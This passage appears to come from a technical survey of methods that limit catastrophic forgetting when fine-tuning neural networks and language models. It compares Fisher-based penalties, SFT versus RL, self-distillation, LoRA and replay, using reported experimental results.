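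Adding up matrices without limit eventually makes every parameter hard to change. Michel therefore keeps a rolling average in which older tasks gradually lose influence. Garg and colleagues do the same in FOPNG and recommend giving the newest task half the weight. At that setting, the first task's share of the average falls to about 3% after five more tasks. FOPNG still keeps the first task's gradients, but it uses a matrix that mostly describes later tasks to determine whether an update is orthogonal to them. A variant avoids this mismatch by multiplying each gradient by its own task's Fisher matrix before storing it.

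### When the local approximation fails

All these methods rely on an estimate that holds only for small steps, but fine-tuning takes thousands of them. Ten equal steps in the same direction move the parameters ten times as far as one, so the quadratic estimate of forgetting is a hundred times as large. For ten undamped co-natural steps like the one in the table, it would be about 2.0, rather than the 0.2 given by adding up the estimates for each step. EWC's penalty accounts for the total distance moved, but it relies on the old task's sensitivity to parameter changes staying constant along the way.

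Sensitivity can change a lot as the parameters move. When the one-parameter yes/no model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, its Fisher value is only 0.0099, because small steps barely affect such a confident prediction. The quadratic formula predicts that lowering θ by 5 will produce a KL divergence of 0.12. The actual divergence is 0.86, about seven times the prediction, and the probability of "yes" falls to 40%. This may be a particular weakness for safety training. If a chat model refuses a harmful request with near certainty, the Fisher matrix will show little sensitivity for that refusal, although a long fine-tuning run could still undo it.

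Recomputing the old Fisher matrix during training would correct some of this, but it requires extra computation and continued access to old data. Michel computes it once per task and treats it as constant, which is reasonable only while the parameters stay close to θ_old. Stored gradients go out of date in the same way. Yadav and colleagues cite a proof that orthogonal gradient descent can preserve old tasks indefinitely, but it applies to an idealised setting in which the gradients of the model's outputs stay almost constant during training.

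The diagonal approximation also fails because it ignores interactions between parameters. Suppose an old output depends only on the sum of two parameters, so that all four entries of F are 100. With the full matrix, the penalty is 2.0 for moving both parameters up by 0.1 and zero for moving one up and the other down by the same amount. The diagonal approximation gives 1.0 in both cases, so it penalises a harmless step and underestimates the penalty for a harmful one by half. If 1,000 parameters acted together in this way, the estimate for moving them all in the same direction by the same amount would be 1,000 times too low.

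Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence of such errors in their own method. They trained an agent on an Atari game and added random noise to its weights. Noise added only to weights that the diagonal Fisher matrix classed as irrelevant should not have changed the score, but it did as much damage as noise scaled by the inverse Fisher matrix, which also reached weights classed as relevant. Both did less damage than uniform noise, so the diagonal was still informative. They conclude that their method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and call its reliance on a single local estimate a significant weakness.

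An ability missing from the old data sample gets no deliberate protection. A Fisher matrix estimated on English exam questions gives little information about how a step would affect Japanese poetry, except where the two depend on the same parameters. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually lack its original training data, so they have to guess which abilities to include.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the pretrained weights instead of old data. It decomposes each weight matrix into *singular directions*, the input and output directions along which the matrix acts most or least strongly, and tries to keep the strongest ones from rotating. The paper reports that these overlap strongly with the directions that are sensitive according to the Fisher matrix, though the two sets are not identical, so the method can miss a sensitive direction along which the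 weight matrix acts only weakly.

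## Experiments with Fisher-based updates

Most tests of Fisher-based updates use small image classifiers, because training them on many tasks in a row takes little compute. Michel's tests of the co-natural gradient, which slows changes to a model's outputs on earlier tasks, are unusual because they include text.

### The co-natural gradient on long task sequences

Michel used four sequences of classification tasks. Two came from the image datasets CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet, each split into 20 tasks of five classes. The third came from Omniglot and had 50 tasks, each of which was to recognise the characters of a different alphabet. The fourth consisted of 13 text datasets for problems such as topic classification, review classification, paraphrase and inference, and Michel fine-tuned BERT on each for 1,000 steps. He used three tasks from every sequence to choose settings such as the learning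 rate, and the others to measure results.

Michel combined the co-natural gradient with plain fine-tuning, with EWC's penalty on distance from the old parameters, and with replay of up to 1,000 stored examples. The table shows average accuracy and forgetting after the last task, in percentage points, over five runs.

| Sequence | Method | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, co-natural | Forgetting, plain | Forgetting, co-natural |
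| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 31.6 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | 50.6 | 54.8 | 11.6 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Replay | 59.3 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Omniglot | Fine-tuning | 20.2 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 12.1 |
| Omniglot | EWC | 71.2 | 67.4 | 22.3 | 8.6 |
| Omniglot | Replay | 70.4 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 5.0 |

Forgetting fell in every row, but with EWC on Omniglot accuracy fell too. The sum of forgetting and final accuracy is roughly the accuracy a model reached on each task before it began to forget. For EWC on Omniglot this sum drops from 93% to 76%, so the model learned much less, although it kept more of what it learned. With replay the sum stays at 83%, so retention improved without reducing initial learning.

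The text results are less favourable. The co-natural gradient raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7% with plain fine-tuning, made almost no difference with EWC (67.8% to 68.1%) and lowered it from 73.6% to 69.4% with replay. Ordinary replay, which uses no Fisher matrix, was therefore the best method on text. Michel reports that adding the co-natural gradient to replay still reduced forgetting, so BERT must have learned the new tasks less well. One possible reason is that the three tasks used to choose the settings all had two classes, while several of the other ten had more.

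The damping, which sets how far the update departs from ordinary gradient descent, controls this trade-off. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, Michel protected only the first task while the model learned 16 others. More damping always led to more forgetting and better learning of new tasks. But with damping between 0.00001 and 0.0001, the model learned new tasks significantly better than with no damping and did not forget significantly more. The main image experiments used only 0, 0.1 and 1, all outside this range, so they may understate how well the method can work.

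### Adapting with very little data

Michel also tested adapting models from one task to another with few new examples and without access to the old task's data. One experiment adapted an English–French translation model, trained on parliamentary proceedings, news commentary and web pages, to Reddit comments using 1,000 sentence pairs. Another adapted an image classifier to 200 species of birds using 200 photographs.

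Each choice of settings gives a different balance between the old task and the new one. Michel therefore plotted every configuration by its scores on the two tasks and compared the methods' frontiers, the configurations that no other configuration of the same method beats on both tasks. In both tests, the co-natural gradient preserved more of the old performance and, to some extent, also reached better scores on the new task. Michel attributes this to the update's resistance to overfitting, since a small, noisy sample can less easily push the model in directions that also hurt the old task.

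This comparison is fairer than picking one configuration per method, but it favours methods with more settings. The co-natural gradient has an extra setting, the damping, so its frontier is drawn from more configurations, and adding configurations can extend a frontier but never shrink it.

### FOPNG and ONG

FOPNG steers each natural-gradient step away from stored gradients of earlier tasks. Garg and colleagues tested it on five image sequences. Three use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One of these shuffles the pixels differently for each task, one rotates the images by up to 40 degrees, and one introduces two new digits at a time. The other two sequences introduce the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in groups. The networks had only about 90,000 parameters for MNIST and 1.2 million for CIFAR. They ran each method five times, and FOPNG stored 80 gradients per task.

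FOPNG beat orthogonal gradient descent on every sequence except the shuffled pixels, where it did poorly. Garg and colleagues suggest that shuffling makes consecutive tasks too dissimilar. FOPNG's advantage over EWC is less clear. It beat EWC on split MNIST and CIFAR-10, but EWC was about equal on the rotated digits and very strong on CIFAR-100. EWC might also have done better on split MNIST with a larger penalty, since the best of the four that Garg and colleagues tried was the largest.

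FOPNG took 40% to 80% longer to train than EWC and orthogonal gradient descent, and its training time grows with the number of tasks. Garg and colleagues did not test it on language models.

Yadav and colleagues tested ONG, which applies the inverse Fisher matrix before an ordinary projection, on two sequences of 15 MNIST tasks. (Garg and colleagues describe its two steps in the opposite order.)

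| Sequence | Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled pixels | Orthogonal gradient descent | 82.7 | 4.2 |
| Shuffled pixels | ONG | 32.5 | 58.7 |
| Rotated digits | Orthogonal gradient descent | 77.7 | 16.1 |
| Rotated digits | ONG | 69.1 | 28.7 |

On the shuffled pixels, ONG had higher accuracy on the last task (96.4% against 93.4%) but scored only 5.4% on the first task, below the 10% expected from guessing. This fits the earlier algebra, in which ONG's steps can still change outputs on old tasks.

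### Faster learning and training history

The natural gradient alone also tends to increase forgetting. In *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, Khawand and Colliaux (2026) trained an image network on each new example only once, apart from replay. Averaged over their tests with new classes, the natural gradient raised final accuracy from 19.6% to 22.2% and forgetting from 18.1 to 24.6 points. They attribute the higher accuracy to faster learning of each task. They also claim in their introduction that the method reduces forgetting, but these averages contradict that.

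*Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to Michel's idea. Its method, TMLN, divides each parameter's gradient by the sum of its Fisher value on old examples and a damping term. Unlike Michel's, this damping varies by parameter and is larger for those whose past movements reduced the loss most. TMLN also replays up to 500 stored examples.

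On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each, TMLN reached a final accuracy of 17.6%, compared with 12.1% for the best competing method, 9.2% for replay and 6.0% for a variant of EWC. These scores are all low, since a model that classified only the last ten classes correctly would score 10%. On CORe50, a set of object images, TMLN's 77.9% was indistinguishable from replay's 77.4%.

Most of TMLN's benefit seems to come from the training history, not the Fisher matrix. On CIFAR-10, the full method scored 51.6%. Removing the history lowered this to 47.0%, but replacing the Fisher matrix with ordinary distance lowered it only to 50.4%.

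EWC's weak result on CIFAR-100 may be due to the shared output layer. TMLN's tests use one output layer for all tasks and don't identify each image's task, whereas Michel's give each task its own output layer. de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, point out that with a shared layer, training on each new example also lowers the outputs for old classes. This effect varies from example to example, so a penalty that depends only on the parameters cannot cancel it. In their alternative, learning and preservation compete inside the network, which must settle into a stable state before each update. They argue that the resulting update approximates one rescaled by the old task's full Fisher matrix, although the method stores only the diagonal.

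Language models also use the same output layer for every task, so tests that give each task its own output layer may overstate how useful Fisher-based methods would be for a chat model.

### Tests on language models with over a billion parameters

In *FGGM*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B on TRACE, the eight-task sequence that severely damaged LLaMA-2's arithmetic. Their method, Fisher-guided gradient masking, estimates a diagonal Fisher matrix on the new task, adds up the values for each output neuron's weights, and updates only the neurons with the highest totals, by default the top 30%. The main baseline, MIGU, chooses what to update by the size of the layers' outputs. The general score averages six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the TRACE score averages performance on the tasks learned so far.

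| Training | General | TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.45 | 31.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.89 | 49.22 |
| EWC | 50.81 | 49.69 |
| Replay | 53.66 | 51.64 |
| MIGU | 55.21 | 44.08 |
| Masking, 10% updated | 57.65 | 40.12 |
| Masking, 30% updated | 55.75 | 46.00 |
| Masking, 50% updated | 53.81 | 49.56 |

Masking at 50% beat ordinary fine-tuning on both scores without using old data. Replay matched masking's general score and scored 2 points higher on TRACE. Several methods also had higher general scores than the original model, so the general average mixes new gains with losses, as it did for LLaMA-2.

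The mask's Fisher matrix is computed on the new task, so the mask selects the weights that matter most for new learning and contains no information about old abilities. EWC instead protects the weights that mattered for old tasks. The mask may therefore reduce forgetting mainly by limiting how many weights change. Updating a random 30% of neurons would test this, but Tan and colleagues don't report that control. MIGU is close to such a control, and masking beat it by only 0.5 points on the general score and 1.9 on TRACE.

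The largest test used Qwen2-7B. Masking scored 70.83 on the general tests and 60.77 on TRACE, while MIGU scored 68.92 and 58.66. The comparison didn't include ordinary fine-tuning or replay, so it doesn't show how much masking reduces forgetting at that size.

EWC had almost no effect in this comparison, but it was unlikely to protect the general score because its Fisher matrix came from earlier TRACE tasks, which were unlike the general tests. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, chose data for the Fisher matrix to match the abilities they wanted to keep, and got a better result. They trained all the weights of Gemma2-2B-it, a small chat model, on Lithuanian web text and estimated the Fisher matrix from MMLU questions. They then tested the model on seven benchmarks, each in English and Lithuanian.

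Without EWC, the model's average accuracy dropped significantly. EWC reduced the English losses on all seven benchmarks and improved Lithuanian results on five. The model kept its mathematical ability at penalty strengths above a million. At the highest strength, a trillion, it stayed close to the original and learned little. Its Lithuanian answers tended to become less fluent as the penalty grew.

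Šliogeris and colleagues provide the best evidence here that EWC can work on a language model, but they compared it only with training without protection against forgetting. They estimated the Fisher matrix from MMLU, which was also one of the tests, though mathematics and the other benchmarks provide a more independent check. Their learning rate was 20 times the one Tan and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. The two training set-ups differ too much to compare directly, but a lower rate alone might have prevented some of the forgetting.

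### Storage for a 7-billion-parameter model

The table gives storage for a model with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision; 32-bit numbers would double every figure.

| Stored item | Gigabytes |
| --- | --- |
| The model | 14 |
| Diagonal Fisher matrix | 14 |
| Copy of the old weights, for EWC | 14 |
| 80 gradients from one task, for FOPNG | 1,120 |
| 400 gradients, FOPNG's limit in the MNIST tests | 5,600 |

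The co-natural gradient requires storing only the Fisher matrix, while EWC also requires storing the old weights. Anyone with enough memory to fine-tune all the weights can probably use either method, since the Adam optimiser already stores two extra numbers per weight. Masking uses even less memory during training, because it doesn't need the Fisher matrix after the neurons are chosen.

FOPNG is impractical at this size. Storing 400 gradients would fill 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for training. Tan and colleagues rule out orthogonal gradient descent for large language models for the same reason. Compressing the gradients might help, and Garg and colleagues suggest it as future work.

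### Whether adapters make these methods practical

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) represent the change to a weight matrix W as the product AB of two thin matrices. If a 7-billion-parameter model had adapters with 40 million parameters, one gradient would take 80 megabytes and 400 gradients would take 32 gigabytes, which fits on a single large GPU. But the effect of changing A depends on the current value of B, so gradients stored for an earlier adapter can quickly become misleading. Garg and colleagues' experiments don't include adapters.

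The same dependence complicates EWC. Suppose A and B are single numbers. Changing them from 2 and 3 to 1 and 6 leaves their product at 6, so the model behaves as before, but separate penalties on A and B would penalise this as a large change. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises changes to the product instead. It merges the adapter into W after each task, so storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

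The experiment used a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-100 in stages. The table gives final accuracy and the extra memory needed for the Fisher estimate and penalty during training.

| Fisher matrix | Accuracy (%) | Extra memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.99 | 0 |
| Computed once on the pretrained model | 83.87 | 1 |
| Separate matrices for A and B | 86.41 | 4 |
| For the product AB | 87.91 | 6 |

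The most accurate version used the most memory. Its Fisher matrix needs one number for every weight that the adapter can change, so it takes close to the full 14 gigabytes if adapters cover most of a 7-billion-parameter model. Adapters do save memory elsewhere in EWC. The optimiser needs less, and there is no need for a separate copy of the old weights because AB already records the change.

### How much the Fisher estimate matters

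The accuracies above differ by 4 points between Fisher estimates, even though the basic penalty is the same. The number of examples used for the estimate also matters. Garg and colleagues cite van de Ven's finding that EWC needs large batches to estimate the Fisher matrix. In their own tests, FOPNG gained little from batches larger than 16. It worked reasonably well on average even with one random example, though its results then varied more.

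Optimisers such as Adam keep a running average of squared gradients, which resembles a rough diagonal Fisher matrix and needs no extra computation. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that using this average in EWC worked slightly better than the usual, more exact Fisher estimate in three continual-learning set-ups. Both did much better than penalising all parameters equally, so a rough idea of which parameters matter seems to provide much of the benefit. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't use the average from its original training, because model releases seldom include it.

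## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, adapters and replay

Besides penalising parameter changes, developers can limit forgetting by changing where the training answers come from, which parameters they train, or how much old text they mix in. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually takes its answers from people or another model, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL forgot less than SFT when both did equally well on the new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) showed that much of the forgetting reported for SFT disappears with a lower learning rate and smaller batches.

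### The comparison in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires picking the right software call for a request. They used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. The worked answers for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and from GPT-4o in chemistry.

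The RL runs used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Each group had 64 answers, and a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If 16 of the 64 are correct, the average is 0.25. The update then raises the log-probability of each correct answer with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each wrong answer with a weight of 0.25. The runs used no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

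They trained dozens of models per method with different settings and tested old skills on six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense (two tests), common misconceptions, instruction following and coding. For each method, they then drew a frontier through the models with the best combinations of old and new performance. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task substantially lowered the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old ability until accuracy on the new task became high.

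### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model's outputs to the trained model's, averaged over prompts from the new task, so measuring it requires no old data.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was studied mainly in a toy problem. A small network first learned from 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. In the digit task, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. The network then trained only on digits, and forgetting was measured as its loss of accuracy on clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this problem and 71% in the language models.

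Other measures did worse in the toy problem. The change in the network's internal activations explained at most 55% of the variation. The Fisher-weighted distance between old and new parameters, which elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises, explained 58%, even though the Fisher matrix came from the old task. This may be partly because the Fisher matrix approximates KL divergence only for small steps.

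To test whether a large KL divergence causes forgetting or is only correlated with it, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the answers used for SFT. For each digit, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the wrong labels and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Of all the distributions that give probability only to correct labels, this is the closest to the starting network's. In this toy problem, SFT on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than RL. The same test is much harder for language models, because nobody can list every correct answer to a typical prompt.

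### A question with two correct answers

Suppose a user asks for code that reverses a list. The starting model's correct answers usually call a built-in function and rarely use a loop. The table gives invented probabilities in percent.

| Answer | Starting model | After RL | After SFT on loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in function | 40 | 94.3 | 1 |
| Loop | 2 | 4.7 | 98 |
| Wrong code | 58 | 1 | 1 |

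RL samples the built-in function 20 times as often as the loop and rewards both equally, so in the ideal case the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. SFT on examples that all use loops lowers the probability of the built-in function, even though it was already a correct answer. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 2.0 after RL and 3.8 after SFT. If the examples had used the built-in function, SFT would have changed the model much less.

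Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of RL with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the closest fully correct distribution. The proof needs assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a simple linear classifier. Even if every example is correct, SFT also fits their style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) models reasoning as paths through a graph and proves that SFT drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero when they conflict with the new task.

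### Negative examples, advantage estimates and modes

Song Lai and colleagues also reported in 2025 that RL forgets less, but explained it differently. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's group credits learning from negative examples, which are wrong answers that the update makes less likely. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) say that Lai's group credits a particular *advantage estimator*, the rule that turns rewards into weights such as 0.75 and −0.25.

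Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on the chemistry questions, training on incorrect answers was neither necessary nor sufficient for retaining old skills. A model trained by RL on only its own correct answers kept its old skills about as well as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers forgot about as much as one trained with SFT.

Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that they ran without an advantage estimator. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, in which the model must write an equation that reaches a target number. SFT gained 25.5 points but lost an average of 36.4 on other tests. REINFORCE gained only 7.5 points and GRPO gained 60.4, and neither lost anything on the other tests. But on instruction following, REINFORCE gained 17.8 points and lost 7.7, while GRPO gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. The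 estimator may therefore help somewhat to limit forgetting, even if it isn't the main reason RL forgets less than SFT.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on *modes*, the separate peaks in a model's distribution of outputs. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's, which penalises a model for missing any part of the target. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which lets a model settle on one peak. This would suggest that RL forgets more, and it did in a simulation where the model was a single bell curve. When the curve had gained 0.9 of overlap with the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under RL's objective and 0.64 under SFT's.

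The result reversed with two bell curves. RL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged, while SFT also took weight from the first and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. A language model surely has many modes, so the second simulation is more realistic. However, its SFT runs used a learning rate 15 times as high as the RL runs. At the RL learning rate, SFT didn't reach the new task within 1,000 steps. RL also began to forget when the new task was further from the starting curves.

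### Answers sampled once or repeatedly

Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. The model still forgot a lot, even though these answers should be close to the ideal data from the digit experiment. After training on its own answers to MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tests, compared with 28.9 after training on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.3 after GRPO.

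A likely reason is that repeated training on a few fixed samples moves the model far from the distribution that produced them. The KL divergence from the starting model was 39 after SFT on its own answers and 4 after GRPO. When Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model learned about as much from SFT and forgot little. This takes less computation than sampling at every step, but still requires a way to check which answers are correct.

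### How much a lower learning rate changes

Joshi and colleagues repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. The original SFT runs used batches of 128 examples. The new runs used learning rates five to ten times lower and smaller batches of 16 or 32, which give the model more updates per pass through the data. Each cell of the table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on five other tests, in points. A negative loss is an improvement.

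| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The new settings remove most of the forgetting and also improve learning on MMLU. With the smaller model, GRPO still forgets less, but the gap is less than 4 points instead of more than 20. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate when training on the model's own answers and found that the model learned less, even with ten passes through the data.

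*Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of 0.000005 for the 8-billion-parameter models, but Joshi and colleagues found 0.00005 in the released training script and used that. When they tried 0.000005, the model lost only 1.6 points on other tests, so the large losses in the original experiments probably came from the rate in the script.

Joshi and colleagues trained a larger Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion parameters, on chemistry questions from the same source as those in *RL's Razor*, but did not repeat that paper's RL runs. SFT raised the model's accuracy on chemistry questions from 34% to 69% and lowered its scores across nine categories of existing skills by an average of 1.4 points. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported substantial forgetting at high chemistry accuracy for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear why the results differ.

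The average loss of 1.4 points also combines a larger loss with a gain. The chemistry model's instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 64.2%, while its coding score rose from 60.1% to 65.9%. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests with free-form answers but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Four of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are multiple-choice, so its averages may understate how much forgetting both methods cause.

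RL can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can forget how to solve problems from their own RL training set. In mathematics, problems that models stopped solving offset many of the newly solved ones, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell. By contrast, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction following after RL on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

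### Whether the KL relation holds elsewhere

Across Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line would therefore explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting, much less than the 71% explained by Shenfeld and colleagues' quadratic curve.

Combining tasks probably weakens the relation between KL divergence and losses on other tests. With Llama-3.2-1B, the two kinds of SFT on MMLU had KL divergences of 39 and 48, while those on Countdown had 797 and 1,255. Yet the losses on other tests were slightly smaller after Countdown. The relation also fails within MMLU, where SFT on the model's own answers had the lower KL divergence but the larger loss. KL divergence separates GRPO from SFT well but is less reliable for ranking different kinds of SFT.

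*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the relation between KL divergence and forgetting when models learn facts from documents. On a collection of invented news, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation has only six data points, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The results therefore neither support nor refute the relation for this kind of training.

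### Self-distillation

RL needs a reward, which is often unavailable when a developer has only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes SDFT, which trains a model on its own outputs without a reward. The model, as the student, answers a question. The teacher is the same model, or a slowly updated copy of it, with an example answer added to its prompt. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards them.

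On tool use, adding the example raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 100%. The example contains the correct tool call, which makes the gain less impressive, but the teacher's reasoning was also valid in all 50 cases that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues inspected. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

The theory behind SDFT uses the KL divergence from student to teacher, the same direction as in RL. In practice, the opposite direction worked better at each token. This is some evidence that training on the model's own text matters more than the direction of the KL divergence.

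Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing settings for each method that maximized the sum of new-task gain and old-skill retention. The table gives gains and losses in points.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

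SDFT was clearly better only on the bar exam. With settings that kept the average loss within 3 points, it raised the bar exam score by 18.5 points, compared with 7.3 for SFT. In the runs shown in the table, bar exam training lowered scores on hard mathematics problems by 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT, but instruction-following scores fell by about 23 points with both.

SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much computation to train as SFT, because the student model has to generate answers during training. It worked across a wider range of learning rates than SFT but still needed tuning for retention. On the bar exam, choosing settings based only on the new task's score gained 0.1 points there but lost another 3.1 points elsewhere.

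### Context distillation and low-rank adapters

Padmanabhan and colleagues' method, DiSC, adapts the teacher–student idea to documents, which contain no questions or example answers. It splits a document at a sentence boundary. A frozen copy of the model reads the earlier text and the next sentence, while the student reads only the next sentence. The student learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities for that sentence, so it has to store the content of the earlier text. The method takes little compute because neither model generates any text.

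Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 5,000 invented news passages that contradict or update facts from its earlier training. The scores in the table are percentages, and the new facts were tested with multiple-choice questions.

| Training | New facts | IFEval | Hard mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, rate chosen for new facts | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
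| The same with a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| The same on the model's own rewording | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

DiSC learned the most new facts and kept most of the old skills while training on text that the model hadn't written, so low forgetting doesn't require on-policy text. Having the starting model reword the passages did little to reduce forgetting, which suggests that using the model's own text isn't enough either. DiSC and SDFT both train the student towards the full probabilities of a version of the same model, and this may matter more than who wrote the text.

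At the same learning rate, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but scored 5.3 points lower on new facts. Full fine-tuning with a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting did slightly better than LoRA on every measure in the table, so the adapter's restricted form seems to offer no special protection against forgetting here. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so it might have learned more and forgotten more if its rate had been tuned separately.

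LoRA's results on other models vary. With Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA learned the news as well as full fine-tuning did (45.0% against 44.6%) and scored higher on hard mathematics (36.3% against 23.9%). But the model's score on biomedical questions fell from 67.8% before any training to 62.5% after LoRA training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when they adapted a 205-million-parameter model to mathematical text. They used one low learning rate for every method.

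Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damages skills that a model gained after pretraining. Across seven tests, the amount a model gained from post-training correlated with the amount it later lost, at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the BBH reasoning tasks from 56.5% to 47.4%. Fine-tuning on news raised it to 53.9%, so the model partly recovered an ability by forgetting its post-training.

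### Replay of old or generated text

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses replay in a model with one old and one new mode. SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the old mode's probability to zero. If 10% of the data is old, the best solution gives the old mode 10% probability. In practice, the prompt usually indicates which kind of answer is appropriate, so even a small share of old data can preserve much more of a language model's old behaviour than this analysis suggests.

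When the original data is unavailable, a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model and sample text from it, starting from nothing but the marker that opens a document. They then train on

new-task loss + λ × KL divergence from the frozen copy on the sampled text

where λ sets the strength of the protection. A model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Without replay, each new task destroyed the earlier skills. With text generated by the model itself, it kept all of them.

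In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replay text came from Llama itself or from the training data of OLMo 3, another model. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because Llama then had to learn a second new distribution.

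The experiments measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, the kind of test that fine-tuning usually harms least. The generated text resembled research papers, articles and code rather than conversations. It is therefore uncertain whether replaying this text would protect instruction following or refusals.

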